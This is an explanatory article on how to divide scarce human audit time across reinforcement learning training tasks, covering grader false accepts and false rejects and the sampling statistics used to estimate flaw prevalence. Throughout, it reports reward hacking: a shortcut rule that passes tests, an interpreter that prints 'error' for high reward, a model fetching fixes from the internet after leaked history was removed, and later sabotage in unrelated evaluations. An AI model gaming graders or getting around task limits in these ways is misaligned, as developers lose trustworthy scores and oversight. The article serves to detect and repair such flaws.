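# Allocating scarce human audit effort across thousands of reinforcement learning training tasks

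## Why people cannot review every grader, and what an audit must decide

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach programming, mathematics and office work, on thousands of tasks at a time. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at the companies that build and use such tasks. The interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of a task is that a model gets a high score only if it has done the work.

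Many graders reward incorrect work or reject correct work, and often only a person who studies the task can tell. In an audit, reviewers study some of the tasks in the pool. The audit's value depends on which tasks they choose and what they hope to learn from them.

### One task and its two possible errors

A training task is one problem given to the model, with its instructions, its working environment and its grader. Suppose a small Python library converts written durations into seconds, but a bug makes it stop reading after the first unit, so it returns 3600 for "1h30m". The instructions are to make the converter handle durations that combine several units. The environment is a sandbox, an isolated computer with a copy of the library from before its developers fixed the bug. The grader is a set of tests that the model cannot see. Two of them convert "1h30m" and "2h15m" and compare the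 printed results with "5400" and "8100", and the others check that whatever worked before still works. If every test passes, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. A rollout is one recorded attempt at the task.

Suppose one rollout adds a special rule for hours followed by minutes. All the tests pass and the reward is 1, although the converter still gets "1d4h" and "5m10s" wrong. This is a false accept, in which the grader gives credit to work that does not do the task. Another rollout rewrites the converter to handle every combination, but it returns 5400.0 instead of 5400. The value is right and the instructions never mentioned the number format, yet the reward is 0 because the printed text differs. This is a false reject. A flawed task is one whose grader, instructions or environment produces either error. Many papers call the grader a verifier and the errors false positives and false negatives.

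Both faults occur in real tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, reports low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, and overly strict tests, which enforce details that the instructions left out. A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring models, but it has the same parts as a training pool, and developers use some tasks for both. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, had a task whose instructions specified PostgreSQL while its tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect of SQL. In eight other tasks, the environment lacked the resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably.

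*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a cruder false accept from the training of a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 rollouts ended with exactly the score that program earned.

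### How training reinforces a false accept

A common training procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*, receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here μ is the average reward of the group, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that, of eight rollouts of the duration task, two use the hours-and-minutes rule, one is a thorough rewrite and five fail outright. The two shortcuts get a reward of 1 and the other six rollouts get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each shortcut then has an advantage of +1.73 and every other rollout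 has −0.58, so the update makes the shortcut more likely and the thorough rewrite, which is the only correct solution, less likely. If all eight rollouts later use the shortcut, they all get a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, so this task no longer provides a training signal.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. A model is reward hacking when it earns reward through false accepts instead of doing the task, whether or not it means to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a model converging on unintended solutions that bring a high reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a Xiaomi model, warns that training can reinforce reward hacking and so raise scores without improving the work.

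Whether a model can learn to trigger a grader's errors matters more than how often the grader errs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still scored 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% without the flips. In another, the grader wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", which the model could learn to include, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The experiments used different tasks, and some models tolerate random errors less well than others; one collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. Even so, an auditor with little time has good reason to prioritise repeatable false accepts over sporadic mistakes.

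Learning to hack may also lead models to misbehave more widely. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to hack the company's production coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, including by committing sabotage. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment on open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models hacked consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two open models without telling them that hacks existed, and found that the hacking carried over to some new environments with essentially no other misbehaviour. The evidence is therefore stronger that hacking spreads to new tasks than that it causes wider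 misbehaviour, which seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

### What a full review would cost

A reviewer might need two hours per task to read the instructions, start the environment, run a known solution, study the tests and look at a few rollouts. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 tasks would take 20,000 hours, or ten working years of 2,000 hours each. The total would be 5,000 hours at half an hour per task and 80,000 hours at eight hours per task.

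Careful audits also use more than one reviewer per task. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, an earlier programming benchmark, in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Those 5,097 reviews would take roughly 10,200 hours at the assumed rate of two hours each. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks. Five reviews for each of 10,000 tasks would take 100,000 hours. Smaller projects also require a lot of work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes using 14 reviewers and three stages of human review to produce a final set of 82 tasks. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), which presents a multilingual coding benchmark, describes building software agents to assist reviewers because detailed review took so much time and attention.

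Money is only part of the obstacle. Barber and Denain report that a typical task costs $200 to $2,000, and they cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs to train on it. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour (another assumption), reviewing 10,000 tasks once would cost $2 million, compared with $24 million for the computing. Fifty full-time reviewers would finish in ten weeks. A rich developer could afford that, but it would also have to manage the reviewers, and the interviewees said quality control was harder than finding experts.

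Reviewing every grader once would not be enough, though. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), people and language models did substantial checking on every task in version 2.0 of the benchmark. Half a year later the maintainers had to fix 28 of the 89 tasks (31%, per *Benchmarks as Software*). Nine of the 28 broke because something they relied on outside the benchmark had changed since release, so no reviewer could have seen those faults at the start.

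The model also changes during training. Zarov and colleagues removed the history of code changes from one set of programming tasks because it contained the solutions. In a later audit, they found that the model had instead fetched the code or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 rollouts. Those 24 had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The team therefore audited throughout training, reviewing 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts every one to three days. Even the smallest round would take a person more than 800 hours to read, assuming five minutes per rollout. The team used programs to search the records and confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

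### Three questions that need different reviews

A team that has time to review only 400 of its 10,000 tasks has to choose what it wants to know. It may want to find the worst flaws and repair them before they affect the model. It may want to know the prevalence, the share of all tasks that are flawed, to decide whether the pool is fit for use or whether a supplier has delivered acceptable work. Or it may want to know how many flaws remain after the review.

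Triage means ranking tasks by warning signs, such as unusually high reward, so that people review the most suspect first. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 tasks are flawed, a prevalence of 5%, and a warning sign marks 400 tasks, of which 200 are flawed. If reviewers never miss a flaw, they find 200 flawed tasks by reviewing the marked 400, but only about 20 by reviewing a random sample of 400. The yield, the number of flawed tasks found per task reviewed, is ten times higher under triage, so triage is the better choice when the goal is to find tasks to repair.

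The random sample is better for estimating prevalence, however. Half of the marked tasks are flawed, so applying that rate to the whole pool would overstate prevalence tenfold. Dividing the 200 flawed tasks found by all 10,000 tasks gives 2%, which is too low because nobody reviewed the other 9,600. On average, the random sample of 400 would contain 20 flawed tasks, which gives the correct rate of 5%, and sampling theory provides the margin of error.

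Neither plan measures what the reviewers overlooked. Detectability is the chance that a given reviewer finds a given flaw. If it is 70%, triage finds 140 of the 200 flawed tasks it reaches, and the random sample suggests a prevalence of 3.5%. The shortfall can't be detected from the results with only one reviewer per task. To estimate it, a second reviewer has to examine the same tasks without seeing the first one's notes. Capture-recapture methods then use the overlap between their findings to estimate what both missed. With two reviewers per task, however, 400 reviews cover only 200 tasks, and the estimate applies only to those tasks. After triage by single reviewers in this example, 360 flawed tasks remain, 60 of them overlooked and 300 never opened. Comparing two reviewers' notes on the marked tasks can help estimate only the 60.

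A published audit shows how easily the answers get mixed up. In February 2026 OpenAI described its review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites the result as 59.4% with flawed tests, or about 82 tasks. If the other 362 tasks in the benchmark were all sound, the prevalence would be 16%, but the audit doesn't show whether they were. This selection also favours finding false rejects, because they make a capable model fail. False accepts are more likely to be among the tasks that the model passed.

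Triage helps most when a few tasks cause much of the damage, and there is some evidence that they do. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of weak programming tests in which repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly granted credit. The percentage of tasks with flawed graders doesn't show this concentration, because it counts a task that wrongly grants credit once in a thousand rollouts the same as one that does so every time.

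### What one count refers to

Audits also differ in the unit they count, which may be the flaw, the task, the task family (tasks that share a source, a template or grader code) or the rollout.

| Unit | What one count means | A published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | One defect, however many tasks it touches | Zarov and colleagues: 305 fixes merged during the run, a rough proxy for flaws |
| Task | One problem with at least one flaw | Rajan: 14 of 49 sampled tasks accepted a wrong solution |
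| Task family | A group of tasks that may share a flaw | Zarov and colleagues: 60 environments revealed some form of the reference answer |
| Rollout | One attempt that met the flaw | Zarov and colleagues: 53 of 225 attempts ended at the score for printing "error" |

These figures do not convert into one another. In one public set of coding tasks that Zarov and colleagues used, 519 of 2,698 tasks still had the finished solution in the sandbox. An auditor who counts causes would record one flaw, while an auditor who counts tasks would record 519. Conversely, the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro often gave a single task several labels because it was broken in several ways. The word "environment" adds to the confusion because, as Barber and Denain observe, a coding environment often contains one task, while a simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds.

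Even a count of hackable tasks depends on how hard someone looked. Rajan had a language model write wrong solutions and counted a task as hackable if at least one of them passed its tests. One round of attempts exposed 9 of the 49 tasks, and two more rounds, which used the failures of the first, raised the number to 14. Counts of hacked rollouts change with the model's behaviour during training, so a loophole can go unused for weeks and then appear in most attempts.

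The choice of unit also changes how long the review takes. If 10,000 tasks fall into 150 families and a reviewer spends an eight-hour day on each family's shared code, the review takes 1,200 hours instead of 20,000. It can catch a leak that affects every task in a family, but it will usually miss a wrong reference answer in a single task, because a reviewer is unlikely to notice one without opening that task.

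## The mathematics of sampling tasks and dividing reviewer hours

Suppose a team has 10,000 training tasks and 600 reviewer hours, enough to review 300 tasks at two hours each. The simplest way to choose the tasks is a simple random sample, in which every possible set of 300 tasks has the same chance of selection. The team doesn't need to guess where the flaws are, and it can draw a conclusion about all 10,000 tasks even if the reviewers find no flaws.

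### What a clean sample shows

Suppose that the reviewers never miss a flaw and that all 300 tasks turn out to be sound. The pool may still contain flawed tasks that the sample happened to avoid. If *p* is the prevalence, a randomly chosen task is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* randomly chosen tasks are all sound with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which that probability is only 5%:

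$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean reviews, the bound is 1%, or about 100 flawed tasks in the pool of 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

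If 1% of the tasks were flawed, a random sample of 300 would be clean only about one time in twenty. A clean sample of that size therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the share of flawed tasks, with 95% confidence. A bound of 0.1% would take 3,000 clean reviews. These bounds require random sampling, so 300 clean tasks that a supplier picked to show off its work support no bound.

Finding one flawed task among the 300 raises the upper bound on the prevalence to about 1.6%, but it doesn't show that the prevalence is above 1%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* describes the same asymmetry in disease surveillance, where all-negative tests can show that prevalence is below a chosen threshold, but a single positive test cannot show that it is above.

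The upper bound is a poor number to plan with. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that a cautious bound may backfire when used in a later prediction or decision. They prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (what the team believed before the review) and updates it with the results. If the team starts by assuming every prevalence is equally likely, 300 clean reviews give an expected prevalence of 0.33%, or 33 flawed tasks. A team that planned from the upper bound would set aside time to repair 100, about three times as many.

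Another common prior meant to be neutral gives half as many flawed tasks, about 17. This difference illustrates why Winkler and colleagues recommend using real information instead. If 4% of the tasks in the supplier's earlier pools were flawed, and the team gives that record as much weight as 50 reviews, the expected prevalence is 0.57%, or 57 flawed tasks.

### Reviewers who miss flaws or raise false alarms

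Veterinary authorities face a similar problem when they want to show that a cattle population is free of an infection. They cannot test every animal, and the tests miss some infected ones. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe the usual calculation. The authorities choose a design prevalence, the level of infection they want to be able to detect, and work out the chance that at least one sampled animal would test positive at that level. For training tasks, with detectability *d*, the chance of at least one find is:

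$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

Each review finds a flaw with probability *pd* instead of *p*, so the upper bound after a clean sample becomes 3/(*nd*). At a detectability of 70%, 300 clean reviews give a bound of about 1.4%, or 143 flawed tasks. The team would need about 430 clean reviews to bring the bound back to 1%.

The formula can also help a team decide how many reviews to pay for. Meletis and colleagues describe a surveillance programme's total cost as the cost of testing plus the expected cost of wrongly declaring a population free of infection. Suppose that a review costs $200, that there is an even chance that 1% of the tasks are flawed (otherwise none are), and that missing the problem would waste $1 million of training. With a detectability of 70%, the expected total in dollars is:

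$$200n + 500{,}000 \times 0.993^n$$

The total cost is lowest, at $110,000, with about 410 reviews. It is $121,000 with 300 reviews and $127,000 with 600. All the inputs are invented, and the cost of training on flawed tasks is the hardest to estimate. Meletis and colleagues note the same difficulty with undetected outbreaks.

When the reviewers do find flaws, dividing the observed flaw rate by detectability gives the corrected prevalence. If they find flaws in 2.7% of the sample and detectability is 70%, the corrected prevalence is 3.9%. However, a prevalence of 5.4% and a detectability of 50% would also produce the observed 2.7%. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that one inspector's counts can be used to estimate only the product of the defect rate and the detection rate. More reviews by the same person make that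 estimate more precise but do not separate the two rates.

One way to measure detectability is to plant tasks with known flaws among the reviewers' assignments. If reviewers find 28 of 40, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 84%. The upper bound after 300 clean reviews could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 1.8%. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the estimate too high. Comparing the findings of independent reviewers avoids the need to plant flaws, but it requires other assumptions.

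Reviewers can also label a sound task as flawed. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives the version of the calculation that allows for both mistakes. If *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a sound task, the share of tasks that reviewers flag, *q*, and the corrected prevalence are:

$$q = pd + (1-p)f \qquad\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

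If 3.9% of tasks are flawed, and reviewers catch 70% of the flawed tasks and wrongly flag 2% of the sound ones, they would flag about 14 of 300 tasks, and about 6 of those would be sound. Even a flawless pool would produce about 6 flags. Veterinary programmes largely avoid this problem by investigating every positive result until they confirm or reject it, so Meletis and colleagues can usually treat false alarms as absent. An audit can do the same by requiring a demonstration for each flag, such as a wrong solution that passes the tests.

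### Dividing reviews between high-risk and low-risk tasks

Most of the tasks reviewed in a random sample are sound. Suppose the team can divide the pool into 1,000 high-risk tasks, of which 30% are flawed, and 9,000 low-risk tasks, of which 1% are flawed. The pool then contains 300 + 90 = 390 flawed tasks, a prevalence of 3.9%, and a simple random sample of 300 tasks would include about 12 of them. For the rest of this section, reviewers make no mistakes unless stated otherwise.

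In stratified sampling, the team draws a separate random sample from each group, or stratum. It multiplies the flaw rate in each sample by the size of the stratum and adds the results to estimate the total number of flawed tasks. The standard error measures how much such an estimate typically varies from one draw to another. If stratum *h* has *N* tasks, a flaw rate *p* and *n* reviews, the standard error of the total is:

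$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{N_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

(This leaves out a small reduction that comes from never drawing the same task twice.) The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of observations so that the standard error is as small as possible. Neyman allocation gives each stratum a share in proportion to its size times its standard deviation *S*, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*):

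$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.458 for high-risk tasks and 0.0995 for low-risk tasks. Multiplying each by its stratum's size gives 458 and 895, so the high-risk stratum gets 102 of the 300 reviews and the low-risk stratum gets 198. A high-risk task is about 4.6 times as likely to be reviewed as a low-risk one, although it is 30 times as likely to be flawed.

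| How the team divides 300 reviews | High-risk | Low-risk | Flawed tasks found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 30 | about 270 | 11.7 | 112 |
| Neyman allocation | 102 | 198 | 32.6 | 78 |
| Equal split | 150 | 150 | 46.5 | 82 |
| In proportion to risk | 231 | 69 | 70.0 | 112 |
| High-risk only | 300 | 0 | 90.0 | no estimate for the pool |

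The true total is 390 flawed tasks. A typical 95% interval for it runs from about 240 to 540 under Neyman allocation and from about 170 to 610 under simple random sampling. A simple random sample would need more than 600 reviews to be as precise as Neyman allocation. Reviewing only high-risk tasks finds the most flaws, but the results would be the same whether the low-risk stratum had 90 flawed tasks or 900.

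The equal split finds about 14 more flawed tasks than Neyman allocation and raises the standard error only from 78 to 82. A team that wants both repairs and an estimate can therefore give high-risk tasks noticeably more reviews than Neyman allocation would.

The formula requires the flaw rates, which the team is trying to estimate. Rates from earlier audits or a small pilot sample can serve as guesses. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because each stratum is still sampled randomly. If the low-risk rate is really 3% instead of the assumed 1%, the split of 102 and 198 has a standard error of 118, compared with 134 for simple random sampling.

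Finding too few flawed tasks in the low-risk stratum is a more awkward problem. With a 1% flaw rate, reviewers who check 198 tasks find two flawed ones on average, but 14% of the time they find none. The estimate for that stratum and its calculated standard error are then both zero, although 90 flawed tasks remain there. The rule of three is more useful in this case because it gives an upper bound, showing that up to 3/198 of the stratum, or about 136 tasks, could be flawed.

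When review times also differ, the best share of reviews for each stratum is proportional to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the time per review. If a high-risk task takes four hours and a low-risk task takes one, 600 hours cover about 76 high-risk and 296 low-risk reviews. The square root keeps the adjustment modest, so the high-risk stratum still gets about half of the hours.

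### Ranking tasks by what a review is likely to achieve

Two strata are a coarse division. For triage, a team can give each task a score of its own:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{p_i \times h_i \times d_i}{c_i}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the task is flawed, *h* is the harm the flaw would do in training, *d* is the chance that a review finds it, and *c* is the number of hours the review takes. The score is the expected harm exposed per hour of review. Harm depends on how often training uses the task and how easily the model can learn to exploit the flaw.

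Suppose task A has a 30% chance of a flaw with a harm of 1, and task B has a 5% chance of a flaw with a harm of 10 because training uses it ten times as often. Reviewing either task takes two hours and has a 70% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. Task C has a 60% chance of a flaw with a harm of 1, but reviewing it takes 14 hours and has only a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The score, which is the expected harm found per review hour, is 0.105 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.021 for C, so C ranks last even though it is the most likely to be flawed.

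Search theory provides the basis for a score of this kind. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, study a searcher who looks for one hidden object in a set of boxes and may overlook it. If the searcher knows the probability of each box, the quickest search on average always opens next the box with the highest value of:

$$\frac{p_i(1-\alpha_i)^{m_i}\alpha_i}{t_i}$$

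In this formula α is the chance that searching a box finds the object if it is there, *t* is the time a search takes and *m* is the number of times the searcher has already looked in that box without success. The triage score adds harm, because some flaws matter more than others. A pool also contains many flaws instead of one object, so the proof doesn't fully apply, but the trade-off between probability, detectability and time does.

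The effect of failed searches carries over too. Suppose a reviewer who detects 70% of flaws finds nothing wrong with task A. The chance that the task is flawed falls from 30% to 11%, and a second, independent review would have an 8% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 0.7% for a first review of a low-risk task. If the harm and the review time are equal, it is better to review a cleared high-risk task again than to open a low-risk one. This holds only if the second reviewer might notice a flaw that the first one missed.

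Someone who can anticipate a fixed ranking can exploit it. In Clarkson and Lin's game, an opponent hides the object to make the search last as long as possible. Hiding it in each box with a probability proportional to *t*/α makes all the boxes equally attractive at the start, and this is the opponent's best strategy in several special cases. The searcher's best reply is generally to choose at random among several search orders. A supplier who knows which warning signs lead to a review can similarly let quality slip elsewhere, so the team has a reason to choose some reviews at random even if it only wants to find flaws.

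### Estimating prevalence from a risk-weighted sample

Reviewing only the 300 tasks with the highest scores would again give no estimate for the pool. The team can instead give each task a known chance of selection that rises with its score and is never zero. It can then correct for the uneven selection. The estimated number of flawed tasks is:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The estimator adds up *y*/π over the tasks in the sample *s*, where *y* is 1 for a flawed task and 0 for a sound one, and π is the task's chance of selection. A flawed task with a 10% chance of selection therefore counts as ten when it is drawn. It is drawn one time in ten on average, so its average contribution is one, which is the correct count. This makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the true total. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018)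 credits the method to Horvitz and Thompson and mentions its use for counting animals.

Under Neyman allocation, a high-risk task has a 10.2% chance of selection and a weight of 9.8, while a low-risk task has a 2.2% chance and a weight of 45.5. If reviewers find 31 flawed high-risk tasks and 2 flawed low-risk ones, the weighted estimate is 304 + 91 = 395 flawed tasks, close to the true 390. Without weights, 33 flawed tasks in a sample of 300 would give an estimate of 11%, or 1,100 flawed tasks.

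Thompson, Yang and Farooq (2026) use this approach at Pinterest to estimate the prevalence of content that breaks the platform's rules, measured as the share of views rather than the share of items. Each day they draw a random sample, using machine-learning scores to make risky and widely viewed content more likely to be included while keeping the estimate unbiased. A multimodal language model labels the sampled items. The equivalent measure for a training pool is the share of rollouts that come from flawed tasks, which is often closer to what a developer wants to know.

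A team can make a task's chance of selection proportional to its risk. In the example, this gives 231 reviews to high-risk tasks and 69 to low-risk ones. Reviewers find 70 flawed tasks, six times as many as under simple random sampling, but the standard error is still 112. If the team knows the flaw rates, the two methods have the same standard error whatever the rates are, apart from the small effect of not drawing a task twice.

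The drawback is that each flawed task found in the low-risk stratum carries a large weight, adding 130 to the estimate. Half the time, the 69 low-risk reviews find nothing, and the estimate omits that stratum's 90 flawed tasks. The method is also more sensitive to wrong guesses about flaw rates. If the low-risk rate is actually 3%, the standard error rises to 187, compared with 134 for simple random sampling.

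The weights are correct only if reviewers finish the sample. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes teams that review the videos with the highest risk scores first, so the ones left unreviewed tend to have low scores. Suppose the reviewers in the example complete all 102 high-risk tasks but only 99 of the 198 low-risk ones, and find one flaw among those 99. The planned weights then give a low-risk estimate of 45 instead of 90.

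The blog recommends post-stratification, which multiplies the flaw rate among finished reviews in each score group by the group's true size. A flaw rate of 1/99 in a group of 9,000 tasks gives an estimate of about 91 flawed tasks. The correction assumes that, within each group, flawed tasks are as likely as sound ones to have finished reviews. That assumption would be violated if reviewers put off the most confusing tasks.

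### Tasks from the same family

All the calculations so far treat each task as a separate piece of evidence. But a single fault, such as the leaked solutions that Zarov and colleagues found, can affect many tasks in a family. After a reviewer has checked 19 tasks from a family, the twentieth usually adds little information about the rest of the pool.

The design effect measures the loss. Suppose the sample contains *m* tasks from each selected family, and ρ is the correlation between the flaws of two tasks in the same family. It is 0 if belonging to the same family makes no difference and 1 if the tasks in a family are either all flawed or all sound. Compared with a simple random sample of the same size, the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger by a factor of:

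$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

If the 300 tasks come from 15 families of 20, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The sample is worth 300/10.5, or about 29 independent tasks. If all 300 are sound, the upper bound on prevalence is roughly 10%, compared with 1% for 300 independent tasks. With ρ at 0.1, the same sample would be worth about 103 independent tasks. A team therefore needs a rough idea of the correlation before it makes any claim.

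The remedy is to take fewer tasks from more families. If the pool consists of 500 families of 20, the team could review two tasks from each of 150 families. The factor would fall to 1.5 and the 300 reviews would be worth 200 independent ones. But a reviewer has to learn each family's shared code, so a new family costs more than another task from a familiar one. If learning the code takes *C* hours and each task then takes *c* hours, the most efficient number of tasks per family is about:

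$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If reviewing a family's code takes six hours, reviewing each task takes one hour, and ρ is 0.5, the best number of tasks to review per family is about 2.4. At either two or three tasks per family, 600 hours of review provide the equivalent of 100 independent tasks. Reviewing all 20 tasks in each family would cover 460 tasks in the same time, but they would be equivalent to only about 44 independent tasks. If ρ were 0.05, the best number would be about 11 tasks per family.

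### Following each flaw to its siblings

Correlation between tasks in the same family makes a sample less informative, but it also helps reviewers find flaws. If 3.9% of tasks are flawed and the correlation ρ is 0.5, each other task in a flawed task's family has a 52% chance of being flawed. That is well above the 30% rate in the high-risk stratum, so a reviewer who finds a flaw has good reason to check the rest of the family next.

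Steven K. Thompson's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989) turns this habit into a sampling method. Surveyors start with a random sample. Whenever a sampled unit meets a chosen condition, they add its neighbours, then the neighbours of any of those that also meet it, and so on. Thompson's examples include surveys of a rare bird, where a sighting at one site often means more birds are nearby. For training tasks, the condition is a flaw and the neighbours are the other tasks in the family.

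Suppose the 390 flawed tasks are spread across 60 families, 30 with 12 flawed tasks each and 30 with one each. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5. The team reviews a random sample of 180 tasks, then reviews the whole family of every flawed task it finds. On average, this takes 300 reviews in total and finds 71 flawed tasks, compared with 12 for a simple random sample of 300.

The raw rate, 71 out of 300, would suggest that 24% of the pool is flawed. It is six times too high because the additional reviews all went to families where reviewers had already found a flaw. The simplest unbiased estimate ignores those additional reviews and uses only the flaw rate in the initial 180. Thompson also gives a version of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator that makes use of the siblings. Reviewers find all *k* flawed tasks in a family if at least one of them was in the initial sample of *n*₁ tasks. The probability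 of that is:

$$\pi = 1-\binom{N-k}{n_1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n_1} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{n_1}{N}\right)^k$$

Each family in which reviewers found a flaw through the initial sample adds *k*/π to the estimated total. A family with 12 flawed tasks has a π of 19.6% and adds 61. A family with one flawed task has a π of 1.8% and adds 56. The amounts are similar because the family with 12 flawed tasks is about 11 times as likely to be found. Thompson shows how to reduce the variance further by averaging the estimate over every initial sample that would have led to the same final set of observations.

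In this example, the method is better for finding flaws than for estimating prevalence. Its standard error is about 137, slightly below the 143 from the initial 180 tasks alone but above the 112 from a simple random sample of 300. Thompson found a similar pattern on a map of 400 squares, each either empty or containing objects. With an initial sample of 10 squares, the variance was 1.7 times that of a simple random sample with the same expected number of observations. The two methods were equally precise at 50 initial squares, and the adaptive method was more precise only above that number.

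The method does better when the quantity varies widely within a cluster. On another of Thompson's maps, only 9 of the 400 squares contained any objects, and one square could hold more than 80 while its neighbour held one. The adaptive design was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling on that map. The number of hacked rollouts per task might vary this way if one task in a family has hundreds and the related tasks have only a few.

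Adaptive sampling also works with the other designs in this section. *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) gives unbiased estimators for an initial sample from several strata. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling Design with Primary and Secondary Units* (Thompson, 1989) covers samples of larger units that contain smaller ones, as families contain tasks. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Forest Inventories* extends the method to an initial sample with unequal probabilities, in which thicker trees are more likely to be selected. A team could likewise start from a risk-weighted sample of tasks.

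The total number of reviews is unpredictable, though. Finding one flawed task in a family of 500 would commit the team to 499 more reviews, and stopping halfway would leave *k* unknown and the weight for that family wrong. If the reviewer can identify the cause, such as a solution file left in the sandbox, a script can check every sibling for it within minutes, but the estimate then covers only tasks with that fault. Missed flaws also bias the estimate, because a reviewer who overlooks the only flawed task from a family in the initial sample never opens its siblings.

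## What proofs and controlled training runs show about reward as a warning sign

The triage score requires a guess at how likely each task is to be flawed. The training record is the easiest place to look for clues, because it already contains the reward for every rollout. An unusually high reward may mean that the grader accepts wrong work or that the model has learned the task. A team needs other information to tell these cases apart.

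### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a model that trains against a single, unchanging grader. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is a common name for training with automated graders.) They assume that the grader never rejects correct work, so every accepted response is either correct or a false accept, which they call a hack. If the grader accepts a share *p* of all responses, and a share *q* of those are false accepts, the share of all responses that are correct is:

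$$p(1-q)$$

The average reward is *p*, whatever the value of *q*. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of responses early in training and 30% of those are false accepts, so 42% of all responses are correct. If the acceptance rate later rises to 90% and the share of false accepts among accepted responses rises to 60%, only 36% of all responses are correct. The average reward has risen by 30 percentage points, while the share of correct responses has fallen by 6.

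With a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls whenever:

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the correctness lost as false accepts make up a larger share of accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more responses.

False accepts can reinforce themselves, because they contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. A larger share therefore pushes the model harder towards them. The effect also depends on the rejected responses, since a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour false accepts even more, or may hold them back.

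Moya and colleagues simulated this with small models that choose among fixed responses, starting with two-thirds of responses accepted. When 10% of the accepted responses were false accepts, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. In another test, they kept the starting share of false accepts at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Depending on the change, correctness began to fall early, began to fall later, or kept rising. An early count of false accepts is therefore a reason to review a task soon, but it doesn't predict how training will go.

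### Why the training record cannot expose false accepts

Suppose the rollouts of the duration task include the special rule for hours followed by minutes. The task's owner may consider that rule good enough, in which case every accepted solution is correct. Or the owner may want the converter to handle every combination of units, in which case the rule is a false accept. The grader, the starting model and all the random choices in training are the same in both cases.

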